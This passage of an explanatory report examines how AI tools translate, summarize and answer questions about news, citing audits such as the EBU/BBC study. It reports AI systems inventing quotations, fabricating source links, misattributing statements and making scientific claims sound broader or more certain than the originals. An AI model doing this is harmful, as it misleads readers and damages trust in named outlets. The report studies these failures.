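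Models translate smaller languages much less accurately. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on 43 Ghanaian languages, using 300 sentence pairs per language from a Bible website, and none was both good and consistent. News could be harder to translate, because Bible translations are often among the few texts in such languages that models are trained on.

Swahili varies from country to country. Translators without Borders (2020) compared Google Translate's Swahili with the Swahili of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. In health advice about when a family could "take care of the funeral themselves", Google translated "take care of" with a verb that makes no sense with a funeral in Congolese Swahili. "Timu", the ordinary Tanzanian word for a team, often suggests a sports team in eastern Congo. A reviewer in Tanzania could therefore approve a translation that confuses Congolese readers.

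Results also depend on the direction of translation. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) adapted a small translation model to several East African languages. The model scored 55.8 from Swahili into English but 48.3 from English into Swahili on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For Kikuyu, it scored 43.8 into English and 30.7 from English. Part of this gap may come from the measure, since exact matches are rarer in languages that pack more grammar into each word. If the gap is real, a foreign correspondent who translates a Kikuyu interview into English gets better output than a Kikuyu reader who translates the resulting article.

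Even translation into English can go badly wrong. In September 2026 the BBC's Welsh-language service posted a story on Facebook, which translated it into English as a story about two farmers who had "completed an ethnic harvesting challenge". In *Trust tech translation?*, Holderness (2026) relays a Bluesky user's explanation that the story was about a 24-hour sheep-shearing marathon for charity. The post's web address supports the part about shearing, since it includes the words "her gneifio eithriadol", Welsh for "exceptional shearing challenge". The address also places the farmers in north Powys, which the translation changed to "the Powys village". Most readers would notice that "ethnic harvesting" makes no sense but would have no reason to doubt the reference to a village.

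### When machine translations become training data

When someone uses software to translate an article into a small language and publishes it unchecked, a developer's program can collect the page as an example of the language. The next model learns the errors, and people use that model to produce more pages. Faulty sentences have little effect in a language with billions of human-written ones, but they can make up much of the available text in a small language.

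The largest measurement, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), used web pages collected between 2017 and 2020, so it is now quite old. It examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, all of which had a counterpart in at least one other language. Of these translated sentences, not of the whole web, 57.1% belonged to sets that covered three or more languages. In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence existed in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

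Few publishers pay people to translate a page into eight languages, so Thompson and colleagues suspected that software had produced many of these translations. An automatic quality score supported this, with translations of sentences that existed in eight or more languages scoring 6.2 points lower than translations of those that existed in only two. They could run this check only on pairs of large languages, so their conclusion about small ones is a plausible inference. The content was also poor. In a sample of the most widely translated English sentences, 40% were conversation or opinion, mostly from articles on topics such as tips for new boat owners. Such text gives a model bad grammar and little news to learn from.

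According to an audit in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), only 42.2% of the documents labeled Yiddish in mC4, a collection of web text widely used as training data, were genuine, good-quality Yiddish. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew.

Wikipedia is the largest source of text in some languages. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* cited a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for some models translating Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine they estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

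*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili Wikipedia articles it audited (41.5%), either because a bot or Wikipedia's own translation tool had created them or because bots had made most of the recent edits. Across all the languages in the audit, the share was 13.3%. A person may have corrected a flagged article before publishing it, and the method misses text pasted in from other translation programs.

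This evidence shows that machine translations are getting into the supply of training text. It is less clear how much worse they make the next model, partly because companies keep their training data secret. Machine-translated text can also be useful. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers developers about 4.8 trillion tokens of it in 36 languages, made for training models. An earlier project, *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), started from good English pages and proposed that enough of their structure would survive imperfect translation to help languages such as Swahili and Welsh. Its developers chose the pages and knew which text was machine-made, but developers who collect such text by accident don't know its quality or origin.

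Machine-translated text is hard to filter out of training text. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tested detectors on Swahili and Afrikaans, but only with output from the same four translation systems used to train the detectors. The web contains the output of many other systems, including some that no longer exist.

Some Wikipedia communities have dealt with the problem at the source. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021, began by deleting almost everything on it, MIT Technology Review reports. In September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee decided to close the edition. Its reasons were that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades and that machine-generated articles were often nonsense that could misrepresent the language (Meta-Wiki, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, 2025).

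Wikipedia editors restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors, according to a 404 Media report quoted in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026). Since October 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned contributors in every language when they paste text that carries traces of a major chatbot. Contributors can ignore the warning, and a small edition may have nobody to check what they add.

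### A flawed report or none

The best argument for publishing these translations anyway is that many readers would otherwise get nothing. Community outlets in Kenya, Senegal and Uganda are testing tools that turn a brief in English or French into Wolof or Swahili audio within minutes, according to the Media Diversity Institute's *Exploited Labour, Invisible Voices*. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) notes that Wikipedia's volunteer editors in smaller languages also struggle, partly because they lack source material in those languages, and that writing tools would help them greatly.

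This argument is convincing for Swahili or Hausa. A reader who learns about an election abroad from a story with two or three awkward sentences is much better off than one who never hears of it. The argument is weaker for Fongbe, where people rated the translations as poor or nearly useless. The languages with the fewest news reports also tend to have the worst machine translations.

Speakers of these languages may have other sources of news without AI translation. CNTI notes that Nigerian broadcasters work in more than 20 indigenous languages, so listeners may already have local news and lack mainly foreign stories. Many Greenlanders can read Danish. A wrong report can also do more harm than a missing one, for example by sending readers to the wrong hospital. A publisher can reasonably accept more errors in a football report than in instructions for an epidemic.

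Polar Journal (2024) reports that the Greenland newspaper Sermitsiaq, which has published every article in Danish and Greenlandic since 1958, now uses an AI translator. The paper still employs four full-time translators, who can recognize a nonsensical Greenlandic sentence before it is published, whereas Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost nobody who could do that.

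## How automated summaries change a news story

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave out most of a story. A model can therefore mislead readers by which facts it drops or how it rewords the rest, even if every sentence it writes is true.

### How a model shortens a story

A language model summarizes an article the same way it translates one, by predicting one token after another, without needing to list and rank the facts first. Training on many articles with their summaries, along with people's ratings, makes it more likely to include the kinds of facts that summaries usually keep.

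McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, calls its summarizing tool the "content scaling agent". TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* describes how it works. An editor enters the address of a published story and picks up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. Anthropic's model Claude then writes the new version. In April 2026 the Herald published a bullet-point version of its nearly 1,100-word story about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales customers use to weigh themselves. The new version had 212 words, including the AI notice at the bottom.

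A summary that cuts about four fifths of a story's words can change its meaning. For example, a model could shorten "Police are looking for a man who they believe may have seen the fire start" to "Police hunt man over fire", which makes a possible witness sound like an arsonist. The easiest words to cut are often the ones that limit a claim, such as "may", "in mice" or "according to the company", because the sentence is still grammatical without them.

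### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers often measure summaries with two fractions:

Faithfulness = statements in the summary that the source text supports ÷ all statements in the summary

Completeness = key facts that the summary keeps ÷ all key facts in the source text

Suppose the story about the maternity ward in Porto now has 20 key facts. Five are the main points: a ministry report recommended closing the ward, the minister has put off the decision until March, the ward will not close before then, women who have booked can still give birth there, and the hospital is hiring two obstetricians. The other 15 are supporting details. One model writes:

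"A ministry report has recommended closing the maternity ward. Births there fell 15% last year. Two obstetricians have resigned. The nearest other ward is 30 kilometers away."

The story supports all four statements, so faithfulness is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. Completeness is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, which is reasonable for such a short text. But an expectant mother who reads this will probably think that the ward is about to close. Another model writes:

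"The maternity ward will not close before March. The minister has put off a decision on a report that recommended closing it. Women who have booked can still give birth there. Births fell 16% last year."

This summary makes five statements, two of them in its second sentence. The figure of 16% is wrong, so faithfulness is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Completeness is again 20%. The second summary is worse on these two measures, although it is much more useful to the expectant mother.

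Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, propose a measure that treats main and supporting facts differently:

Fact Preservation Score = (main facts kept ÷ all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept ÷ all supporting facts)

The second factor lowers the score of a summary that fills its space with details. The first Porto summary keeps one main fact and three supporting ones, so it scores 1/5 × (1 − 3/15) = 0.16. The second keeps four main facts and no supporting ones, so it scores 4/5 × 1 = 0.80.

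| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Fact Preservation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false statement, but misleading | 100% | 20% | 0.16 |
| One wrong number | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |

This score has its own weaknesses. It depends on which facts are chosen as the main ones, a choice Fahimi and colleagues leave to GPT-4.1. It also doesn't penalize a summary for adding a false statement, so it can supplement a measure of faithfulness but not replace it.

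*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured both fractions for eight models on 150 English documents. Of these, 25 were news stories and the rest ranged from medical papers to meeting transcripts. Three people judged each sentence of each summary after reading arguments for and against it written by other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most faithful, with 89% of its sentences free of errors, but its summaries kept only 53% of the key facts. These models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer errors. Better models can't reduce omissions as much, because a short summary has no room for everything.

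### Lost, merged and outdated facts

Apple's notification summaries had to fit the news into a line or two on a phone screen. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and Apple's software shortened a New York Times alert about it to "Netanyahu arrested", though nobody had arrested him. The next month, a summary of BBC alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The BBC complained because the false report appeared under its name, and the error helped lead Apple to withdraw the feature temporarily.

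A model can also merge separate people or events. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used McClatchy's tool to produce an article about Eric Swalwell, a member of Congress whom several women had accused of sexual assault. One sentence mixed up different women's experiences, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". The original story's reporters checked the new version but missed the error, perhaps because they recognized the individual details. The paper later removed the line without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, told CJR that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from.

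McClatchy has another AI tool that combines summaries of several published articles into a list. In The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*, a reporter at the company's Tri-City Herald describes errors that union members found in these lists. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston. Others wrongly attributed material to the Herald, including community guides that local organizations had written as publicity. Readers would have thought a journalist wrote these guides.

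Clairvoyant Brewing, a brewery in Boise, announced in January that it planned to close and in February that it would stay open. The Idaho Statesman reported both announcements correctly, but in June it published an AI-compiled list that included the brewery as closing. Co-owner Mike Edmondson told The Stranger that sales have been down 20% to 50% depending on the month, and that people still call every week to ask whether the brewery is open. Other factors may also have affected sales, but the calls are hard to explain without the list. The list could have matched the January article exactly. Comparing a summary with its source can't reveal whether the facts have changed since the source was published.

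The Stranger reports that union members checked dozens of lists and found errors in many of them. It gives no exact count, and the union was bargaining with McClatchy over AI, so these cases are better evidence of the kinds of errors that occur than of their frequency.

McClatchy relies on its journalists to catch such errors, but many of them object to the tool. More than 30 of the Sacramento Bee's 40 journalists withheld their bylines from the tool's articles, according to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026). McClatchy also has fewer people to check articles since it laid off at least 90 unionized staff in September 2026 (Mills Rodrigo, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, 2026). The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. Two months later, executives told employees that the company's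 survival depended on rebuilding it around AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. McClatchy has tentatively agreed with one union to have people review articles that AI produces from journalists' work and to label AI content clearly. But a reviewer who doesn't know the original reporting will probably miss more errors like the one about Swalwell's accusers.

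### A paraphrase printed as a quotation

On April 14, 2026, the New York Times published an article about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, whose Liberals had just secured a majority. Several members of parliament had left the opposition Conservatives to join them. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech, "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", and then demanding that they resign that night and run in by-elections the next day. The paper also printed it on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

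Poilievre had never said this. Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, reports that the reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations from it. The words were the tool's own summary of Poilievre's comments. The Times declined to name the tool.

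A reader called Iris noticed the problem within a day. On April 15 she replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky, saying she had looked through Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The Times didn't correct the article until May 1. The spokesperson attributed the delay to the reporter not being a regular Bluesky user.

The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that when a member switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, says that Poilievre didn't call such politicians "turncoats" in that speech and that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

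Removing the quotation marks might not have been enough to make the sentence accurate, because it said Poilievre demanded immediate resignations when he had actually proposed giving voters the right to remove members by petition. He may have called for resignations on other occasions, but the sentence would still have been wrong as a summary of the April speech.

A language model can make this mistake because it generates quotation marks the same way it generates any other token. News articles often put them after a politician's name and the word "said", so the model is likely to produce them there even when it doesn't have the exact words. The tool supplied a link to the video, and listening to it would have exposed the error. The Times requires editors to review anything that involves generative AI, but an editor who sees only the finished article can't easily tell an invented quotation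 from a real one.

### Summaries that claim more than the research

News about science and medicine depends heavily on the limits of a finding, including who took part, how many people benefited and how sure the researchers are. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined whether models keep these limits. Ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts (the short overviews at the top of scientific papers) and 100 full medical articles.

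Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It can drop the number or group, so that a result about some patients becomes "patients benefit". It can change the past tense to the present, turning "the drug reduced pain" in one trial into "the drug reduces pain". Or it can turn a result into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug". They counted how many of the originals and how many of the summaries contained at least one such broad claim.

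Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarize them, 65 of its summaries did, and when it was also told to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Depending on the instructions, the share containing a broad claim rose by 45 to 60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o, 26 to 67 for DeepSeek and 69 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Claude models did best, ranging from a decrease of 1 point to an increase of 20. The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

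For the medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. If 20 of 100 expert summaries contained a broad claim, for example, that ratio would mean about 55 of 100 model summaries did, which is less than three times as many.

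Some of these broad claims are harmless. If a large trial shows that a drug reduced pain, "the drug reduces pain" may be a reasonable conclusion, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified such claims. The experts were also writing for doctors, and ordinary news reports would probably have done worse. Still, someone who asks for a summary of a paper should get the paper's own claims, and several widely used models often made broader ones.

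Newer models also change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers or rewrite them as if for the New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original. Small versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 changed the level of certainty in about 75% of the newspaper versions, and GPT-5.4 nano did so in 44%. Across the rewriting tasks, most models made claims sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain.

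Shortening alone can't explain this, because the models had only one sentence to rewrite. Claude and Gemini also wrote in the style of science journalism, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", and dropped the hedges. Human journalists do this too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of findings were exaggerated in the media, though the measures differ too much for a direct comparison. People also disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When 129 people rated some of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the average rating better than a typical rater did, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single judgment.

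The two studies disagree about how to reduce the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower when the program always picked the most probable token than when it sometimes picked others. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable token made changes in certainty more common. Instructions reduced the problem in their tests but didn't eliminate it, whereas telling the program to be accurate made the problem worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The studies used different models and tasks, so a newsroom would have to test such settings on its own system.

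Models may also exaggerate because of how they interpret broad claims. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did, including conclusions worded as general truths. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such wording for reporting science, while the human participants clearly disliked it. Paywalls may also contribute, because they often leave a tool with only a paper's abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged the main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. That study tested one model on one publisher's journals. All of this research predates the models of autumn 2026, which may be more careful.

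### Are summaries worse outside English?

Two studies seem to show that language makes little difference. Min and colleagues tested seven of their eight models on Chinese versions of the same 150 documents. The mix of error types was similar in both languages, and they concluded that faithfulness depends on the model rather than the language. But the mix can stay the same while the number of errors grows, and their scores were clearly lower in Chinese:

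| Model | Faithfulness, English | Faithfulness, Chinese | Completeness, English | Completeness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 82.7% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 80.3% | 54.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.1% | 78.4% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 77.1% | 39.2% | 24.8% |

The share of sentences with an error was about 50% higher in Chinese than in English, and Llama also left out far more of the key facts in Chinese. The test itself may explain some of the gap. GPT-4o had translated the documents into Chinese, and translated text may be harder to summarize than an original, even though another model and bilingual reviewers checked the translations for mistakes. The people judging the Chinese summaries may also have been stricter.

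Fahimi and colleagues compared English with nine other languages or varieties, including German, Japanese and Korean. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 9.73 out of 10 for faithfulness in English and 9.66 in the others, and two other models had even smaller gaps. But the scores came from an AI judge that rated nearly everything almost perfect, a flaw that Fahimi and colleagues criticize in such judges. The texts also came from computer screenshots rather than news stories, and professionals had translated them from English. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that news summaries are equally good in all these languages.

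In another test by Fahimi and colleagues, severe compression made summaries less complete but not less faithful. When five models had to fit several related English documents into 100 words, the judge's overall scores fell from between 9.1 and 9.4 to between 4.2 and 6.8. Its scores for avoiding hallucination also fell by about 5 points, which Fahimi and colleagues attribute to the judge treating the many missing details as if the models had made things up. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, found that constraints such as length limits could reduce unfaithful output by up to 30%, perhaps because a shorter text contains fewer statements that can be wrong. They also found Arabic output less faithful than English, but they used prompts designed to provoke errors, so the difference may not be the same in ordinary use.

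Automatic judges can also hide differences between languages. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognize unfaithful text, with guessing scoring 50%. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 69.6% in English but only 57.5% in Hindi. A judge that is close to guessing will give good and bad Hindi summaries similar scores. A much larger version of the same model scored 79.6% in English and 76.7% in Hindi, so the choice of judge can strongly affect how reliable the scores are in a given language.

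The best of this evidence, the human judgments of Chinese summaries, suggests that summaries are moderately less faithful outside English, at least for 2024 models. None of these studies covers a language with as little training text as Fongbe or Kikuyu. Models that translate poorly into Fongbe are unlikely to write good summaries in it, and an automatic judge may be just as poor at evaluating them.

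## Chatbots that answer questions about the news

A chatbot's answer about the news is harder to check than a summary of a known article, because the chatbot finds its own sources, which may be old, unsuitable or in another language. About 10% of people surveyed worldwide now use chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

### From a question to an answer

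Suppose a reader asks, "Is the maternity ward in Porto closing?" The model's training ended months ago, so it writes a search query such as "Porto maternity ward closure". A search system compares the query with an index of web pages and returns the closest matches. Software then selects passages from some of those pages and adds them to the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

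The search may turn up an old page. If it finds only a January article about the report that recommended closing the ward, even a faithful answer will mislead an expectant mother, because the minister has since put off the decision. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC, gives many real examples. When the BBC asked about bird flu in spring 2025, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Three of the four chatbots named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, and one of those answers also gave the date he died. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to such errors, describes an answer in which Copilot said NATO had 30 members. The answer accurately cited a 2023 article, but Sweden had since joined.

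A chatbot can also use a page that is recent but unsuitable. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated a lewd joke from a satirical Radio France program as if it were news. The link it gave led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of this material.

If the search finds nothing useful, the model can still write an answer from patterns in its training text. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered in Finnish that none had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The chatbots in the study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

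Even when a chatbot finds the right page, it can misread it. One source used by ChatGPT reported 219 weather disasters in 2024. Researchers had enough information to investigate 29 of them and found that climate change had intensified 25. ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" events, which lowered the share from 86% to 11%.

Chatbots can also make attribution errors independently of other mistakes. In the "Key Quotes" section of Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, one quotation could not be found anywhere, and another reworded what a union leader had said. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, but SVT had only reported other people's criticism. Several chatbots also invented links to broadcasters' websites. Norway's NRK worried that readers who followed one would think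 the broadcaster had deleted an article. Such errors matter because some people scan the citations for news outlets they know and take them as a sign of credibility, Columbia Journalism Review reports.

### The study by the EBU and the BBC

For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the questions in 14 languages between May 24 and June 10, 2025. Some broadcasters added questions about local news. In total, 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the local ones. The main results cover only the shared questions.

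The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. In 6% of the answers, the chatbot failed to separate opinion from fact. Including minor issues, 81% of the answers had a problem.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Quotations (where the answer had any) |
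|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini's result raises the overall figure considerably, since the other three chatbots averaged about 34%. Its main problem was sourcing, and 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. But it had the fewest significant factual errors, excluding those in quotations. These errors affected 14% of its answers, compared with 20% of ChatGPT's.

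The chatbots did worst on stories that kept changing. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### Differences between languages

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of answers (the Finnish broadcaster Yle produced two sets, one in Finnish and one in Swedish). The EBU doesn't name the broadcaster behind each figure and warns that it didn't design the study to compare languages. Each set had only about 120 answers, so chance could move a result by about 9 percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the whole range, but some broadcasters' journalists may also have judged the answers more strictly than others.

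The BBC and Deutsche Welle (DW), the two broadcasters whose results are public, both asked their questions in English. The BBC found significant issues in 37% of the chatbots' answers, including those about local news. DW found them in 53%, according to its *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). Because these results differ by 16 points within one language, it is hard to attribute the differences between other broadcasters to language.

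Links are easier to compare because software can count them. Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one link than answers in other languages. Georgia's broadcaster GPB also found that most answers to its questions in Georgian relied on English-language summaries, even though it had told the chatbots to use its own site. Readers of smaller languages may therefore have fewer ways to check an answer, and some links may lead to pages they can't understand.

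### Changes since the BBC's first study

In February 2025 the BBC published a similar study of the same four chatbots, using answers from December 2024. It found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. In the second round, the BBC's figure was 37% of 237 answers, a fall too large to be chance. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and those with context from 22% to 13%. But accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

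The first round used paid versions of several chatbots and the second used only free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger than measured. But the organizers of the second round had to choose their questions further ahead, which left fewer about breaking news and may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

### How much the 45% can bear

For accuracy, "significant" meant an error that "could materially mislead the reader". For sourcing, it also covered every answer without a direct link. So a correct answer about Türkiye and the European Union counted toward the 45% if it had no link, just like an answer that got a law wrong. The 20% for accuracy is a better guide to how often these chatbots misinformed people.

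Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check, often with a phrase like "according to Radio France" and no link. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects that the instruction caused this, so Gemini would probably have had fewer sourcing problems without it.

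In other ways the test was easy. The organizers didn't look for questions that chatbots would get wrong. They started with questions that people had typed into search engines and kept the 30 on which the most broadcasters had published something. Many broadcasters normally block chatbots from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. But the test used free models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paying users may have had better ones.

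The journalists knew that every answer came from a chatbot, but not which one. They may sometimes have guessed, because Copilot's answers were short and Perplexity's often came with long lists of links. They didn't judge any answers written by people, so the study can't show how many news articles would have failed the same test.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results because chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. The EBU says in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. It has also joined a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", which wants AI companies to take more responsibility for how they handle news. These interests may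 have made some judges strict about harm to their own employer's reputation. But they don't account for factual errors such as naming the wrong pope, and project staff at each broadcaster checked the evidence for every issue marked as significant.

The only company reply in DW's article is one OpenAI gave the BBC in February 2025, before the larger study. OpenAI said ChatGPT helps users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", but didn't address how often the answers are wrong.

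### Better answers in 2026, if the question is right

Newer chatbots do well when the question is precise. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with web search over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), based on that day's articles. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Of the models' 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct.

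Suzgun and colleagues also gave four of the models 100 English questions that contained a false detail. For example, one article cited the Center for Progressive Reform's figure that the White House had begun or completed 53% of Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. The right choice was "Insufficient information to answer", but a model could easily pick 53%.

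| Model | Ordinary questions, six languages | Questions with a false detail, English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested |

People often misremember who said something, so the second column matters. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. But Suzgun and colleagues wrote these questions to mislead, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users get such answers.

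The first column probably overstates the models' accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had a small advantage on questions it had written. Its high score doesn't show that Google has fixed Gemini's sourcing problems, because a model could choose the right option without a useful link.

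Most of the 1,497 wrong answers came from the search stage. In 39%, the model had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33%, it had used a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. Three AI models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which was also tested, sorted the errors into these types. All three agreed on only 55% of the errors, so the shares are approximate. Still, improving the search would probably prevent more of these errors than improving how the model writes answers from the pages it finds.

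Publishers' blocks also affect what a search can find. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and the two OpenAI models almost never did. The BBC tells AI companies' software to stay off its site and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this. Companies that comply have to find the BBC's facts elsewhere. In everyday use, chatbots may therefore have less access to good reporting than they had in the EBU's study.

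### A second audit with the opposite ranking

Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots 3,136 questions, many of them about American politics, and published the results in *Introducing NewsBench* in May 2026. ChatGPT did best, with at least one factual error in about 9% of its answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained an error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

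Some of the mistakes were serious. Gemini's answer on health insurance in Arkansas listed premium increases of 65% to 67%, but the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude credited two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a member of Congress who had died months earlier. The American broadcaster NPR had attributed the quotations to Adelita Grijalva.

Grok ranked near the top in Suzgun and colleagues' test but last in Forum AI's, while ChatGPT ranked higher in Forum AI's test than in the earlier one. The two tests used different versions of the chatbots and also measured accuracy differently. Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact per answer, whereas Forum AI looked for any error in the whole text. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 5 statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 statements has about a 33%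 chance. A chatbot that writes longer answers can therefore look much worse on Forum AI's measure even if each of its statements is just as reliable.

Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its panel of experts 86% of the time. Judges that are wrong in one case out of seven could considerably change an error rate as low as 9%. The gap between 9% and 43% is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are uncertain.

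### Questions in Hindi

Accuracy in Suzgun and colleagues' test was between 89% and 91% in five of the languages and 79% in Hindi. Every model did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, the error rate was still about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages.

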